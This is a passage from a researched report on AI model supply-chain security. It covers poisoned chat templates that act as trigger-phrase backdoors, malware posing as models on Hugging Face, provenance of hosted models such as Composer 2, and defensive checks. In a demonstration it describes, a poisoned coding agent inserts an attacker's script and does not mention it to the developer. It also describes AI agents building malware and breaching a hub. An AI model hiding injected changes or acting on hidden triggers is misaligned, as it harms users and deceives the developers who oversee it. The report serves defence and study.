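Fogel and colleagues tested 18 models from seven families, with 1 to 72 billion weights. In one experiment, the trigger was "please answer precisely" and the hidden instruction was to give plausible but wrong answers. They asked each model 500 factual questions under each of four conditions, with a clean or poisoned template and with or without the phrase. Average accuracy was 89.6% with the clean template and no phrase, and 14.8% with the poisoned template and the phrase. Neither the phrase nor the poisoned template alone made much difference. The attack worked about equally well in four programs for running models, because each passes the template's output to the model.

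Results for agents varied more. On AgentDojo, a set of simulated office and banking tasks, the attack succeeded in 68.9% of triggered trials with GPT-OSS-20B, 60.9% with Mistral-8B and 19.2% with Qwen3-8B. The Qwen model often ignored the inserted instruction while reasoning, or ran out of tokens before it finished. The researchers warn against treating these failures as a safety feature. Still, timdedid used a much smaller Qwen model, so timdedid's attack may have failed often.

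A separate demonstration used OpenHands, a popular open-source coding agent, with a 14-billion-weight model. The trigger was a common developer request, "make it production ready". The agent did the work, but it also added a link to the attacker's script to the web page it was building, and didn't mention the link when it explained its work to the developer. The script then ran in the browser of anyone who opened the finished application. A sandbox around the agent would not have helped, as with any flaw in finished code. In five trials without the phrase, the generated files were clean. Five trials are few, but the clean results are unsurprising because the two templates' output matched exactly without the trigger.

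The researchers also uploaded poisoned models to Hugging Face, whose scans raised no alarm. The scans looked for known malware, unsafe pickle instructions, dangerous model formats and vulnerable binaries. A poisoned template is plain text with ordinary conditions, so it matched none of these, and no scanner checked what the text would make a model do. File size also limited the scanning of the trojans. According to KIberblick, the hub's virus scan covers only files under 2 GB. A model with 9 billion weights, like one of Mir2k's, takes up about 4.5 GB even at 4 bits per weight, so the virus scan probably skipped it.

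Checking templates would have been manageable. In April 2026, Fogel and colleagues counted only 3,130 distinct templates in about 180,000 GGUF repositories. One person spending ten minutes on each could read them all in about three months, and software could do most of the sorting. The researchers propose flagging any template that searches the user's message for a specific string and then inserts a system instruction. An attacker could disguise the string by encoding it, but an encoded string in a chat template is itself a reason to look more closely. The researchers reported the problem to Hugging Face and LM Studio, another program for running models, but neither had committed to a fix when they published.

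### Fake models that contained only malware

The best evidence of actual harm comes from a cruder attack. In October, Pluto Security reported 31 malicious repositories from seven accounts, most posing as small Qwen2 models for testing. *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* (Antipov, 2026) describes the attack. The attacker wanted servers with graphics processors, which are good for mining cryptocurrency, and relied on their owners turning on trust_remote_code. The most popular repository contained no model, only a script that installed a miner and restarted it whenever someone stopped it. Some versions also gave the attacker remote access.

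The 31 repositories had over 32,000 downloads in total, and the hub's automatic checks missed the most popular one. Pluto Security estimates that the attacker's main wallet received about $5,000, which is a small sum but evidence that someone ran the code. Pluto Security also saw nine machines, apparently from one cluster, begin mining at the same moment and stop about six minutes later, perhaps because an administrator stepped in. After Hugging Face removed the first accounts, 19 more repositories appeared within days.

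On 24 November, the company JFrog found a fake Llama model that contained a program for stealing passwords and access keys. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises JFrog's analysis, which concluded that an AI agent had built, uploaded and tested the model under the direction of an unidentified person. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the program ran on the agent's machine and posted the agent's keys to a public repository. Five hours later, the account published a fake Mistral model that had no weights and triggered no warning from Hugging Face. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

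The fake Llama model used repository code, pickle files and a template written to escape its restrictions. By default, Hugging Face's library runs repository code only if the user turns on trust_remote_code, and it runs templates in a restricted environment. Recent versions of PyTorch, the standard software for neural networks, also refuse by default to load pickle files that call arbitrary functions. However, some programs that serve models to many users do not restrict templates. None of these defaults would have stopped timdedid, whose template stayed within the restrictions and relied on the agent to run the command.

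Popularity is a poor guide to whether a repository is safe. In May 2026, a copy of an OpenAI release appeared among the hub's top trending repositories. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) found that the copy reproduced OpenAI's model card almost word for word and included a script that installed a password stealer. The Hacker News (2026) reported about 244,000 downloads in 18 hours, though that number was probably inflated. GitHub stars are also unreliable. The Hacker News' *Hackers Flood Hugging Face and GitHub With 5,000+ Fake Game Cheat Malware* (2026) describes a campaign that used 3,501 Hugging Face pages to advertise fake game cheats, in which the attackers' accounts gave one another around 340,000 GitHub stars.

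### What the insurer could check

The insurer could avoid most of these attacks without learning anything about Tern-Java's weights. It could download the consultancy's Safetensors files and quantize them itself, so it wouldn't have to trust the volunteer. It could also leave trust_remote_code off or, if the model needed custom code, read that code before running it.

If the insurer did use the volunteer's GGUF file, it could compare the template with the consultancy's. Fogel and colleagues published a tool for this, but warn that many organisations change templates for good reasons, so a difference is only a reason to read the new lines. More simply, the insurer could supply a template it has already reviewed, because llama.cpp and Ollama both let users override the one in the file. Düzgün's tool, gguf-radar, looks for hidden data and rebuilds the file without it. KIberblick hadn't tested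 the tool and suggests reading its code before running it.

Pinning the revision would have protected an early user of Mir2k's models from the changed template, but the trojan would still have been in the file. Teams can also review their rules for network access, because the fake Llama model sent what it stole to Hugging Face, which a server that loads models has to be able to reach. ThreatRoundup recommends letting such servers download from the hub but not upload to it.

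Starting from the developer's official page is good practice, but it relies on the hub being secure. In July 2026, an autonomous AI agent broke into Hugging Face's internal systems. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reports that the company had seen no evidence of tampering with public models. An attacker who could change official files would defeat most of the checks above, including a comparison with the official template.

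### No documented attack through the weights

None of these reports describes a backdoor in a code model's weights harming a real software team, and Matsuoka's earlier review also found no confirmed case.

How reassuring this is depends on how likely anyone would be to notice. Let d be the probability that, if such an attack had happened, someone would have detected it and published the evidence. Finding no published case then changes the odds that one has happened as follows:

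odds after = odds before × (1 − d)

Suppose someone initially thinks there is a 50% chance that an attack of this kind has happened, so the prior odds are 1. The probability falls to 17% if d is 80%, but only to 47% if d is 10%. Since current tools are poor at detecting unfamiliar backdoors, d is probably closer to 10%. The way researchers discovered the file attacks also suggests that d is low. Düzgün could search for readable text, Pluto Security found backup files that the attacker had left in a test account, and the attacker in JFrog's case leaked its own keys. A team whose agent ran a bad command because of its model's weights would have no such text to find, and might well blame prompt injection or an ordinary mistake.

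Another, more comforting explanation is that criminals have had little reason to put backdoors in weights. Even the Kerkoporta backdoors, which needed little equipment, required a poisoned dataset and extra training. A poisoned template takes fewer than ten extra lines, and the most popular fake Qwen2 repository didn't need a model. The fifth premise looks false at present for attackers who want passwords or computing power from whoever downloads a file. A perfect method for reading weights would not have stopped any of the attacks found that autumn.

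An attacker who wants to stay inside one company's software for years might accept the extra work of training a backdoor into a model, because anyone who reads a malicious template or script can see the attack. If hubs start to check templates and loading code properly, ordinary criminals may have more reason to train backdoors too.

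## Cursor's Composer 2 and its undisclosed base model

Customers of a hosted service don't have the model's files, so they can't check its template or pin a revision, and they depend on the supplier to tell them where the model came from. In March 2026, Cursor, an American company that makes a code editor with a built-in agent, launched a model called Composer 2 without mentioning that it was built on the weights of Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Nothing published about the case shows that either model was compromised. The case is relevant to the third premise, that teams adopt models whose provenance they haven't established, because developers were using Composer 2 in their daily work without knowing whose weights it was built on.

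### From the launch to the admission

Cursor announced Composer 2 on 19 March. *Introducing Composer 2* (2026) credited the improvement over Cursor's earlier models to "our first continued pretraining run", meaning further training on a large body of text. Cursor then used reinforcement learning, rewarding the model for good results on coding tasks. "Continued" implies that Cursor started from an existing model, but the post didn't name it.

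A developer who posts as Fynn found the name within hours. According to VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model*, Fynn routed Cursor's traffic through a proxy, a program that records what an application sends and receives. An outgoing request contained this identifier:

`accounts/anysphere/models/kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast`

Anysphere is the company behind Cursor, "k2p5" stands for K2.5, "rl" stands for reinforcement learning, and "0317" is probably a date two days before the launch. Cursor had blocked this kind of interception for the previous model, Composer 1.5, and soon blocked it for Composer 2 as well.

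Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice president, confirmed Composer 2's connection to Kimi the same day. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) quotes co-founder Aman Sanger as saying "It was a miss to not mention the Kimi base in our blog". By then, Cursor had more than a million daily users and around 50,000 business customers.

Some users also asked whether Cursor had broken Kimi's licence. One of them, in the forum thread *Share your experience with Composer 2!*, quoted a clause that requires products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to prominently display the name "Kimi K2.5". In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), Moonshot congratulated Cursor and said that Cursor used Kimi through the hosting company Fireworks AI under "an authorized commercial partnership". Moonshot didn't say whether the partnership waived the display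 requirement.

The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) later named Kimi K2.5 as the base model and described how Cursor had chosen it. Cursor compared candidates on how well they predicted its own code, how much they knew about coding, how well they kept track of state and how efficiently they ran. A backdoored model could do well on all of these. Rush publicly thanked the Kimi team in *A technical report on Composer 2*. Cursor then stated on its product page that Composer 2.5 used the same Kimi checkpoint. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* points out that Cursor still did not disclose the data it used for its own training.

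### A quarter of the compute

Robinson played down the connection, saying that only about a quarter of the computing power behind Composer 2 went into the Kimi base. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026) and VentureBeat both report the figure as a share of the total, while The Decoder describes it as a quarter of the pretraining. If it refers to the total, Cursor's training used about three times as much computing power as Moonshot's. For Composer 2.5, The Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks* gives Cursor's share as 85%, which would be nearly six times Moonshot's.

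These ratios measure effort and don't show how much of the model's behaviour comes from each company. Cursor began with all of Kimi's 1.04 trillion weights and adjusted them. The largest improvement was on CursorBench, a set of tasks that Cursor took from its own engineers' work. Kimi scored 36.0% on it and Composer 2 scored 61.3%. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a public test, Composer 2 scored 73.7%. Kimi scored 65.1% in Cursor's harness but 73.0% in Moonshot's own tests, so there may have been little improvement on this test.

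A behaviour that appears only under a rare condition could change much less than any of these scores. Training adjusts weights in response to the examples it uses, so if none contains the trigger, it doesn't directly push the model to drop the payload. In the experiment by Hu and colleagues, clean training even strengthened a planted command. But that training was presumably small compared with the pretraining, so the result doesn't show what a run three times the size of the original would do.

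### Working out a model's parent from outside

If Cursor had given the model a neutral identifier, outsiders would have needed other evidence. The strength of any such evidence depends on how much more often it would turn up if the suspected parent were the real one:

odds after = odds before × P(evidence | real parent) / P(evidence | not the parent)

Suppose that a model makes a peculiar mistake that 90% of Kimi's descendants would make, and so would 30% of unrelated models. The ratio is 3, which raises an even guess to 75%. Several independent clues of this strength could make a good case, but one would not. The main kinds of evidence differ in who can collect them and in how well they survive further training:

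| Evidence | What an outsider needs | Effect of further training | How a match can mislead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Identifier | A label that the supplier has exposed | None, but the supplier can rename the model at any time | The label may be old or wrong |
| Configuration | The model's settings file | Usually small | Many models share a design, and anyone can edit the file |
| Tokenizer | The file, or exact token counts from the service | Usually none | Another developer can adopt the same tokenizer |
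| Outputs | Many answers from both models | Can be large | One model may have learned from the other's answers |
| Weights | Both checkpoints | Small after ordinary fine-tuning, less certain after long training | Rarely, though similarity doesn't show which model came first |

Fynn's identifier was strong evidence of a link to Kimi K2.5 because there are few reasons to call an unrelated model "kimi-k2p5-rl". But a neutral name would not have been evidence that Cursor had trained the model from scratch.

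In a footnote to its launch post, Cursor wrote that Composer's tokens were similar in size to those of OpenAI's GPT models, while Anthropic's were about 15% smaller. This was a possible clue to the base model, and anyone who relied on it might have suspected one of OpenAI's. Comparing exact token counts for odd strings, such as rare names or mixed scripts, is much more informative than comparing average sizes. If an unrelated tokenizer gave the same count for one string in three, and the matches were independent, the chance of it matching on 20 strings would be (1/3)²⁰, or about 3 in 10 billion. A match on all 20 would therefore almost prove that two models shared a tokenizer, but they could still have different weights.

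It is hard to tell from a model's outputs where its weights came from, because developers often train one model on another's answers. For example, the Llama model that DeepSeek trained on R1's answers also reacted to political wording, so someone who looked only at its outputs might have concluded that its weights came from R1. A model's statement about its own identity is also weak evidence, because the model could have learned the name from another model's text.

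Comparing weights is the most reliable method when it's possible, because billions of numbers don't agree by chance. The modelDNA tool described earlier could match even a quantized copy to its original. A supplier that wanted to hide the connection could reorder the neurons in a layer. If a layer's output is the sum

y = v₁ f(w₁ · x) + v₂ f(w₂ · x)

then swapping the two terms leaves y unchanged but puts every weight in a different position. A position-by-position comparison would fail, though a careful investigator could first search for the order that gives the best match.

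Composer's weights had also been through unusually heavy training. Cursor reports that each step of reinforcement learning changed them so little that it could send the update as a few gigabytes of compressed data. The whole model would take up about 520 GB even at 4 bits per weight. But small changes can add up over many steps, and continued pretraining had already changed the weights before reinforcement learning began. Only someone with Composer's weights could measure how far they had moved from Kimi's, and VentureBeat's *Cursor's new coding model Composer 2 is here* found no sign that Cursor offered the model outside its own product.

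### Filling in missing family records

Public hubs make model files available, but the records about those models are often missing. Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting*, studied 317,133 language models on Hugging Face and found that more than half of the entries for licence and method of reuse were empty. The method of reuse is how someone made a model from its parent, for example by fine-tuning or quantization.

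Their tool, SemFin, predicts the missing entries using classifiers trained on models whose entries are known. The classifiers use the names of the settings in a model's configuration file, but not their values, along with the labels on the model's hub page. This can work because reuse changes the settings in regular ways. For example, a quantized model gains settings for quantization, and derived models often lose general ones such as temperature. SemFin identified a model's type with 97.7% accuracy and its intended task type with 91.3%. The first result is less impressive than it looks because a model's design largely determines which settings its file contains.

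Ajibode and colleagues then filled in entries for 167,089 models. The number of family chains in which they could trace the method of reuse more than quadrupled, from 31,795 to 131,788. The 75.9% expansion they report is actually the share of the final total that SemFin added. About 37% of the licence patterns they reconstructed contained a conflict, most often a non-commercial model with a descendant released for commercial use.

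A security team should treat these entries as leads. SemFin always makes a prediction, even when it has little evidence, so a wrong entry can look like a right one. It also mainly predicts how a model descends from a parent that the hub already lists. If the volunteer named the wrong parent for the copy of Tern-Java, the insurer would learn more by comparing the weights. SemFin would have had no public file to read for Composer 2.

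A team that knows a model's base model can tell which warnings apply to it. If researchers found a dangerous trigger in Kimi K2.5, Cursor's customers would know to ask whether it also worked in Composer. Before Fynn's discovery, most of them would have ignored such a finding.

### Whether the country of origin matters

The question of disclosure became a political dispute because Moonshot is a Chinese company. In April 2026, the House Select Committee on China's *Chairmen Moolenaar, Garbarino Announce Joint Investigation into Airbnb, Anysphere* (2026) asserted that Chinese models "introduce hidden vulnerabilities", but offered no evidence of one in Composer. The investigation also covered the delivery company DoorDash. Smalley's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (2026) reports that the companies used Chinese models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory.

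In a joint report that November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) compared Chinese models to Huawei's network equipment, which became so widespread that Congress funded a $5 billion programme to replace it. A model could be even harder to remove, since companies can adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin. The committee also argued that Chinese developers increasingly answer to Beijing. A government that can compel a laboratory to act could order it to plant a backdoor, which an ordinary criminal could not do. There is also some evidence that politics influences how the models behave, including the refusals and possibly weaker code that CrowdStrike found in DeepSeek-R1.

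A model's country of origin is useful as a warning only if backdoors are more common in Chinese models, and nobody knows how much more common they are. Suppose 30% of the models a team might choose are Chinese, one model in 10,000 has a backdoor overall, and the rate is ten times higher among Chinese models than among others. Rejecting every Chinese model would then exclude about 81% of the backdoored models, but only about one in 3,700 of the rejected models would have a backdoor. If the rates were equal, rejecting Chinese models would be no better than rejecting 30% of models at random.

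A team also can't tell from a model's origin what happened to it after its developer released it. A criminal anywhere can attach malware to an American model, and poisoned web text can enter any laboratory's training data. A ban on Chinese suppliers wouldn't have stopped a team from using Composer 2, because an American company sold it. Some of the committees' concerns also don't apply to downloaded weights. John Moolenaar, who chairs the committee on China, warned that Chinese companies could hand over data they collect from Anysphere. That is a good reason not to send code to a service in China, but running Kimi on Fireworks' servers doesn't by itself send Moonshot any data. A backdoored agent might try to send data out, and the same restrictions on network access would help wherever the model came from.

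Ruling out Chinese models can also mean giving up a lot of capability. VentureBeat argued in March that few Western open models were strong enough for Cursor's purpose. OpenAI's larger open model uses about 5.1 billion weights for each token, compared with Kimi's 32 billion. But some of the alternatives give a team much more to examine, which is more useful than the model being American. Nvidia, for example, published the training datasets and methods for its Nemotron 3 Super model along with the weights.

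*SpaceX-Owned Cursor Weighs Dropping the Chinese AI Models* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anysphere told the committees it would explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models because of "geopolitical risk". SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor in August, and the companies are training a larger model from scratch. That model would end Cursor's dependence on Moonshot's weights, but customers would still have to trust what Cursor told them about the training data. A foreign government's power over a supplier may be reason enough for a defence contractor to choose another model, but for most teams, a model's origin seems more useful for deciding how much checking to do than as evidence of a backdoor.

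### Whether a hosted model is safer

After reading about malicious downloads, a team might decide to rent a closed model from a well-known company. This avoids some dangers, because the team doesn't load a stranger's files and can identify, question and sue the supplier. The supplier can also repair the model for everyone at once. If a faulty model does harm once in 10,000 requests, a team that sends 1,000 requests a day should expect 0.3 harmful results when the supplier fixes the fault in three days, but nine when the team runs a downloaded copy for 90 days before hearing about the fault.

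The repair depends on the supplier noticing the fault, and the team can do little to help because it doesn't have the model's files to scan. The team may also be unable to keep using the version it tested, because the supplier can replace the model overnight. Quick fixes to a hosted service are usually welcome, but when Cursor blocked Fynn's method, it removed the only direct evidence of the model's origin that customers had been able to see.

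Composer 2 also shows that a closed product can contain an open-weight model. Cursor could support its customers and fix problems centrally, but those customers were also exposed to anything that Moonshot's training might have left in the weights. A fault in one set of hosted weights could reach more than a million people before anyone noticed.

A small team with no security staff is probably still better off with a reputable hosted model than with an unfamiliar downloaded one. A team that can scan a model, pin its version and run it without internet access may reasonably prefer to have the weights, especially if its code is confidential.

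The insurer could get some of the missing control through a contract. It could require a hosted supplier to name the base model and its exact version, give notice before changing either, and keep the old version available while the insurer repeats its tests. Formal records of provenance would make these promises easier to check. Cursor could disclose its own training data, but it would depend on Moonshot to disclose Kimi's. Cursor has the weights, so it can run the scans that its customers can't, and the insurer could ask to see the results before signing.

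## How 16,977 flagged models spread into software projects

Cursor's customers couldn't look up Composer 2's base model, but developers who download models from a public hub can look up a lot about them, including whether a security scanner has flagged them. In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) measured how often flagged models still appear in software. Their results are relevant to the third premise, that teams adopt models whose provenance they haven't established, but few of the flagged models write code and some of the flags are probably false alarms.

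### Where the flags came from

The security company Protect AI scans models on Hugging Face and publishes the results in a database, which Hugging Face uses for some of its warnings. By April 2025, the database covered 1.4 million repositories. In January 2026, Nguyen and colleagues collected the names of 16,977 flagged models from it. The flags cover code that runs when software loads the file, unsafe operations that run when someone uses the model, and hidden changes to the model's architecture, which the database calls backdoors. The scanner can find these changes in the file, but it doesn't check for behaviour that poisoned training data has put into the weights.

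The researchers then searched GitHub for each model's full name, including its publisher, and downloaded every file that contained it. They used Hugging Face's records to find models whose listed parent was a flagged model, and to find Spaces, which are applications that people run on Hugging Face's servers.

| Route | Flagged models involved | Where they turned up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Source code on GitHub | 3,757 (22.1%) | 21,313 places in 5,040 repositories |
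| Software packages | 68 (0.4%) | 185 packages from 111 repositories |
| Fine-tuning | 136 (0.8%) | 419 derived models |
| Spaces | 657 (3.9%) | 1,239 applications |

A few models account for much of this spread. The most mentioned model, with 976 mentions, is a tiny one that Hugging Face made for testing software. Of the 419 derived models, 206 come from four parent models. The package count is a rough measure of this spread because it includes packages from any repository that mentions a flagged model, even if the package doesn't contain the model.

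Nguyen and colleagues stress that developers used these models despite the public warnings. But they didn't compare flagged models with similar unflagged ones, so their study can't show whether the warnings deterred anyone. Some of the code may also have been written before the models were flagged.

### A classifier in 449 repositories

Apart from test models, the most widely referenced flagged model is a classifier that labels text in several languages as positive, neutral or negative. Nguyen and colleagues found 594 references to it in 449 repositories, and also found it in 82 Spaces and identified 24 fine-tuned descendants. Five of the repositories publish container images, which bundle an application with the software it needs to run.

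The study reports 655,000 downloads for the classifier, which may be a monthly figure. In December 2024, the page for the model, lxyuan's *distilbert-base-multilingual-cased-sentiments-student*, showed about 1.9 million downloads in the previous month. It also listed 15 fine-tuned models and 52 Spaces built on the classifier.

Palo Alto Networks' *ScanMe / Models*, part of the site that now hosts the database, describes the type of flag the classifier received as "Arbitrary Code Execution Detected at Model Load Time" and grades it "Unsafe". Nguyen and colleagues don't say what the flagged code does. The training log on lxyuan's page shows an ordinary script saving the weights in PyTorch's older format, as one would expect of a harmless model, though someone could have changed the file later. The page also listed a Safetensors copy, which recent versions of Hugging Face's library load when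 a repository has one, so most up-to-date programs probably never open the flagged file.

One of the study's main examples of the classifier reaching a real product is activepieces, an open-source automation platform that publishes container images. The activepieces file that names the classifier is written in TypeScript, which can't load a Python pickle file by itself, so the code presumably sends text to an outside service that runs the model. Any malware in the model file would then run on that service's machines.

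Only four of the 24 fine-tuned descendants had moved to Safetensors. The scanner hadn't checked most of the others, and several of those it had checked carried warnings. But a descendant can inherit the old file format without inheriting any malicious code. Fine-tuning software loads the parent into memory, trains it and writes a new file. Malicious code in the parent's pickle file would run on the machine doing the fine-tuning, but it wouldn't normally end up in the new file. A backdoor in the weights, by contrast, does nothing when software loads the parent but can pass to every descendant.

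Across the whole study, 43 of the 419 derived models (about 10%) had flags of their own, compared with roughly 1% of the repositories in the database. Inheritance could explain some of the difference, and so could the use of the same tools and formats by people who build on one another's models.

### Four patterns in the code

To see how projects use flagged models, Nguyen and colleagues kept only Python files that weren't tests, which left 1,156 files in 817 repositories. They replaced each flagged name with a marker and turned the code into graphs that show which parts pass data to which others. A program then looked for arrangements around the marker that recurred across projects. After removing duplicates, the researchers had 195 arrangements, which they sorted into four patterns:

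| Pattern | What the code does | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct usage | Passes the model's name straight to a function that downloads or loads it | A project loads a model with trust_remote_code turned on |
| Local propagation | Keeps the name or the downloaded file's location in a variable, and loads the model later | A script downloads a file and opens it with joblib, which uses pickle |
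| Method propagation | Passes the name through a function that the project's developers wrote | A function called yolo_detector downloads a model and prepares it for use |
| Condition-guarded propagation | Downloads or loads the model only if some condition holds | A script loads a checkpoint with PyTorch's protection against pickle code turned off |

Flagged models most commonly spread into software projects through direct usage and local propagation. A reviewer can find direct usage with a text search, but when a model's name passes through variables and functions, the line that loads the model may not contain its name.

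None of the patterns checked the model's provenance or compared its hash. Their conditions only settled practical matters, such as which model to load or whether a copy was already on disk. However, the search could have missed pinned revisions, a useful precaution, because the researchers had first removed almost all text strings except the model's name, and a revision's identifier is a text string. The result for hashes is more reliable because comparing them usually takes a separate function call, which would have stayed in the graph.

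### False alarms and unused names

A flag can mean several things. According to Protect AI's *PAIT PKL 101*, one type means that a file contains "potentially suspicious code" that nobody has conclusively judged malicious. In May 2026 the database graded a model published under Nvidia's name "Suspicious" (Palo Alto Networks' *nvidia / GEM-X*), though it is probably not malware. Nguyen and colleagues don't report how many of the 16,977 models had each grade.

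Scanners also make mistakes. In tests reported in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (2026), PickleScan wrongly flagged 16 of 252 harmless files and missed five of 84 malicious ones. Another scanner, Fickling, flagged all 252 harmless files. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) found that Hugging Face displays the most severe label that any of its scanners assigns, which increases false alarms. The site showed "Unsafe" for harmless models that used a common way of adding custom code, and "Safe" for malicious test models in a format that no scanner could read.

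A model's name in a file is even weaker evidence, because it might be in a test, a tutorial or a long list of models that the program never loads. The study of code patterns included only 817 of the 5,040 repositories. The researchers found 554 places where a program loads a flagged model in a way that could trigger the flagged problem. That is a small fraction of the 21,313 mentions, but this part of the study covered only the most common frameworks.

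The figure of 554 could also be too high. In 261 cases the code left out or turned off an available safeguard, but leaving it out matters less with recent software, which is safer by default. In another 48 cases the developers had explicitly turned on trust_remote_code, which is harder to excuse. In comments published with the paper, the conference reviewers pointed out that it gives no evidence that anyone could exploit the uses it identifies. Nguyen and colleagues themselves call the flags "risk indicators".

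The search also missed some real uses, such as those in private code or in programs that assemble a model's name while running. The study's count is therefore neither a maximum nor a minimum for the number of projects in danger. Its best evidence is about developers' habits, which other researchers have studied more directly.

### How developers choose and record models

*Software Dependencies 2.0* (Yasmin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) examined 401 open-source projects that rely on downloaded models for their main functions. Each had at least 100 GitHub stars, and the code dated from February 2024. In 58.9% of the projects, the models' names appeared only in the source code. Only 21.2% named every model in a configuration file or a README, the introductory document of a project. That share was 13.5% among projects that used several models and 29.5% among those that used one.

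Only 47 projects (12%) specified a model's version. The others would get the publisher's latest upload each time they downloaded the model afresh, including any later changes like Mir2k's.

Developers may have other priorities. In *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse*, Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026) surveyed 50 people who publish models on Hugging Face and 95 who use such models in software. Among the users, 40.3% called a model's size critical to their choice, 37.5% called its documentation critical, and a quarter called disclosure of the base model critical. When asked for their three main worries about reusing models, 42.1% of users included models that perform worse than advertised, and 18.9% included security vulnerabilities.

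Only 31.4% of the surveyed users and 27.9% of the surveyed publishers had traced a model's ancestry beyond its immediate parent. When people verified a base model, they relied mostly on the hub's labels, academic papers and the publisher's reputation. About 15% of users said they audited the model by hand or inspected its weights, but weights reveal so little that it is hard to know what these users learned. About 5% of the invited users responded, and they may well care more about documentation than most users do.

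In the survey, only 22% of publishers said they fully documented more than four-fifths of their models. The most common reason they gave for leaving information out was lack of time, and few cited trade secrets. In most cases, a team that asks a publisher for a model's ancestry might therefore get an answer.

### Why a model is harder to update than a package

Suppose researchers find a flaw in a Java library that the insurer uses. A file in the insurer's project lists each library and its version. A tool compares this list with a public database of flaws and alerts a developer, who can install a corrected version and run the project's tests, though many teams ignore such alerts.

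A flaw in a model would be harder to deal with at every stage. There is often no list to check, and a model's name without a revision doesn't identify particular weights. Nguyen and colleagues found no tool that does for models what these alerts do for packages. They overstate a little when they say that nothing ties a model's name to a verified hash, since Hugging Face lets users pin a revision by its hash. But no tool does this automatically, as package managers do when they record the exact files a project uses.

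Installing a corrected model is also riskier than installing a corrected library. A programmer can fix a library by changing a few lines, whereas retraining a model can change its answers to requests unrelated to the flaw. A team that doesn't pin a revision may get these changes without noticing, but a team that pins one won't get the correction until somebody updates the pin.

The correction doesn't reach fine-tuned models by itself, either. If Δ is everything that the consultancy's training changed, then

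W_Tern-Java = W_Tern + Δ

and the old Tern weights remain part of Tern-Java after the laboratory publishes better ones. The consultancy could try adding Δ to the new weights, but it trained Δ to work with the old ones, so it would have to test the result and perhaps repeat the fine-tuning.

### When the parent disappears

If the laboratory withdrew Tern, the effect on its descendants would depend on how their publishers had packaged them. Tern-Java is a complete checkpoint, so it would keep working. Some publishers instead release an adapter, a small file of changes that software applies to the base model when it loads. One of Nguyen's code examples works this way. If Tern-Java were an adapter, new installations would fail because they couldn't download Tern. This would be inconvenient, but it would at least prompt someone to look for the cause. Machines with a saved copy of Tern would keep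 working.

Tern would probably still be available under other names. *Cataloguing Hugging Face Models to Software Engineering Activities* (González, Franch and colleagues, 2026) found many models with almost identical descriptions, partly because users re-upload other people's models with little or no change. One copy of a Llama model had a description almost identical to those of 290 other models.

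Finding every descendant would be difficult, and deleting the original would not remove them. The sentiment classifier is again an example. One model fine-tuned from it, Hugging Face's *distilbert-new2*, names it as the base but gives the training data as "an unknown dataset". Another repository names the classifier in its configuration file (Hugging Face's *Upload 2 files*), which a search of the hub's parent labels could miss. Outside Hugging Face, Spark NLP's *Multilingual distilbert_base_multilingual_cased_sentiments_student_pr_1_pipeline pipeline DistilBertForSequenceClassification from Lyubka* (2025) appears from its name to be a repackaged copy, credited to a different person.

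Publishers and users surveyed by Ajibode and colleagues said they mostly test their own model's behavior when they suspect a flaw in its parent model. That makes sense for a bias that shows up in ordinary answers, but a team that tests for a backdoor without knowing the trigger may wrongly conclude that its model is unaffected.

### What carries over to coding tools

González and colleagues catalogued 5,027 models for software engineering among the 2.93 million on Hugging Face in May 2026. Even allowing for the duplicates they removed and the general models that people also use for coding, code models are a small minority on the hub, so we can't apply Nguyen's 22.1% to them.

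A study like Nguyen's would also miss most use of coding tools. The classifier is part of the finished software, so its name has to appear somewhere in the code or settings. Tern-Java helps write the insurer's software but isn't part of it, so its name would appear only in the settings of a developer's editor or harness. If someone later found a backdoor in Tern-Java, searching the insurer's repositories for "Tern-Java" would probably find nothing, even if the model had written half the code.

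Only some of these file problems apply to code models. Newer code models usually come as Safetensors or GGUF files, which avoid the risks of pickle. But trust_remote_code is just as dangerous with a code model, and a harness that runs commands adds dangers that a sentiment classifier doesn't have.

The habits probably carry over, since many of the same developers choose both kinds of model from the same hub. Dependence on a few base models is a particular concern for code models. In the first quarter of 2026, publishers created nearly 410 software-engineering models that named one of the main model families as their base, and 253 of those named Qwen. A backdoor in a popular Qwen base model could reach many coding tools, although the 253 models don't all descend from one checkpoint.

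This is good evidence for part of the third premise, that teams adopt models without establishing where they came from. Many teams don't record which version they have. We still don't know whether models with backdoors in their weights reach teams this way, because the scanner that produced these flags doesn't look for such backdoors.

The insurer could keep its own list of the models in its developers' editors and harnesses, with each one's revision, file hash and known ancestors. It could also record which model helped write each change to its software. If a warning about Tern appeared, the insurer would know which machines to disconnect and which code to review again.

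## Signatures and bills of materials for models

The insurer's list of models would depend largely on what publishers say about their own files. Natanzi and Tang recommend signed files, reproducible builds and bills of materials against tampering in the supply chain, and all three let others check a publisher's statements. They are relevant mainly to the third premise, because a team that used them would learn much more about where its models came from than about what those models do.

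### From a hash to a signed statement

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short number. With SHA-256, the usual choice, the number has 256 bits, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. A team with the right hash can therefore tell whether it has the right file. But a hash on the download page does little to protect against someone who can edit that page, because they can replace both the file and the hash.

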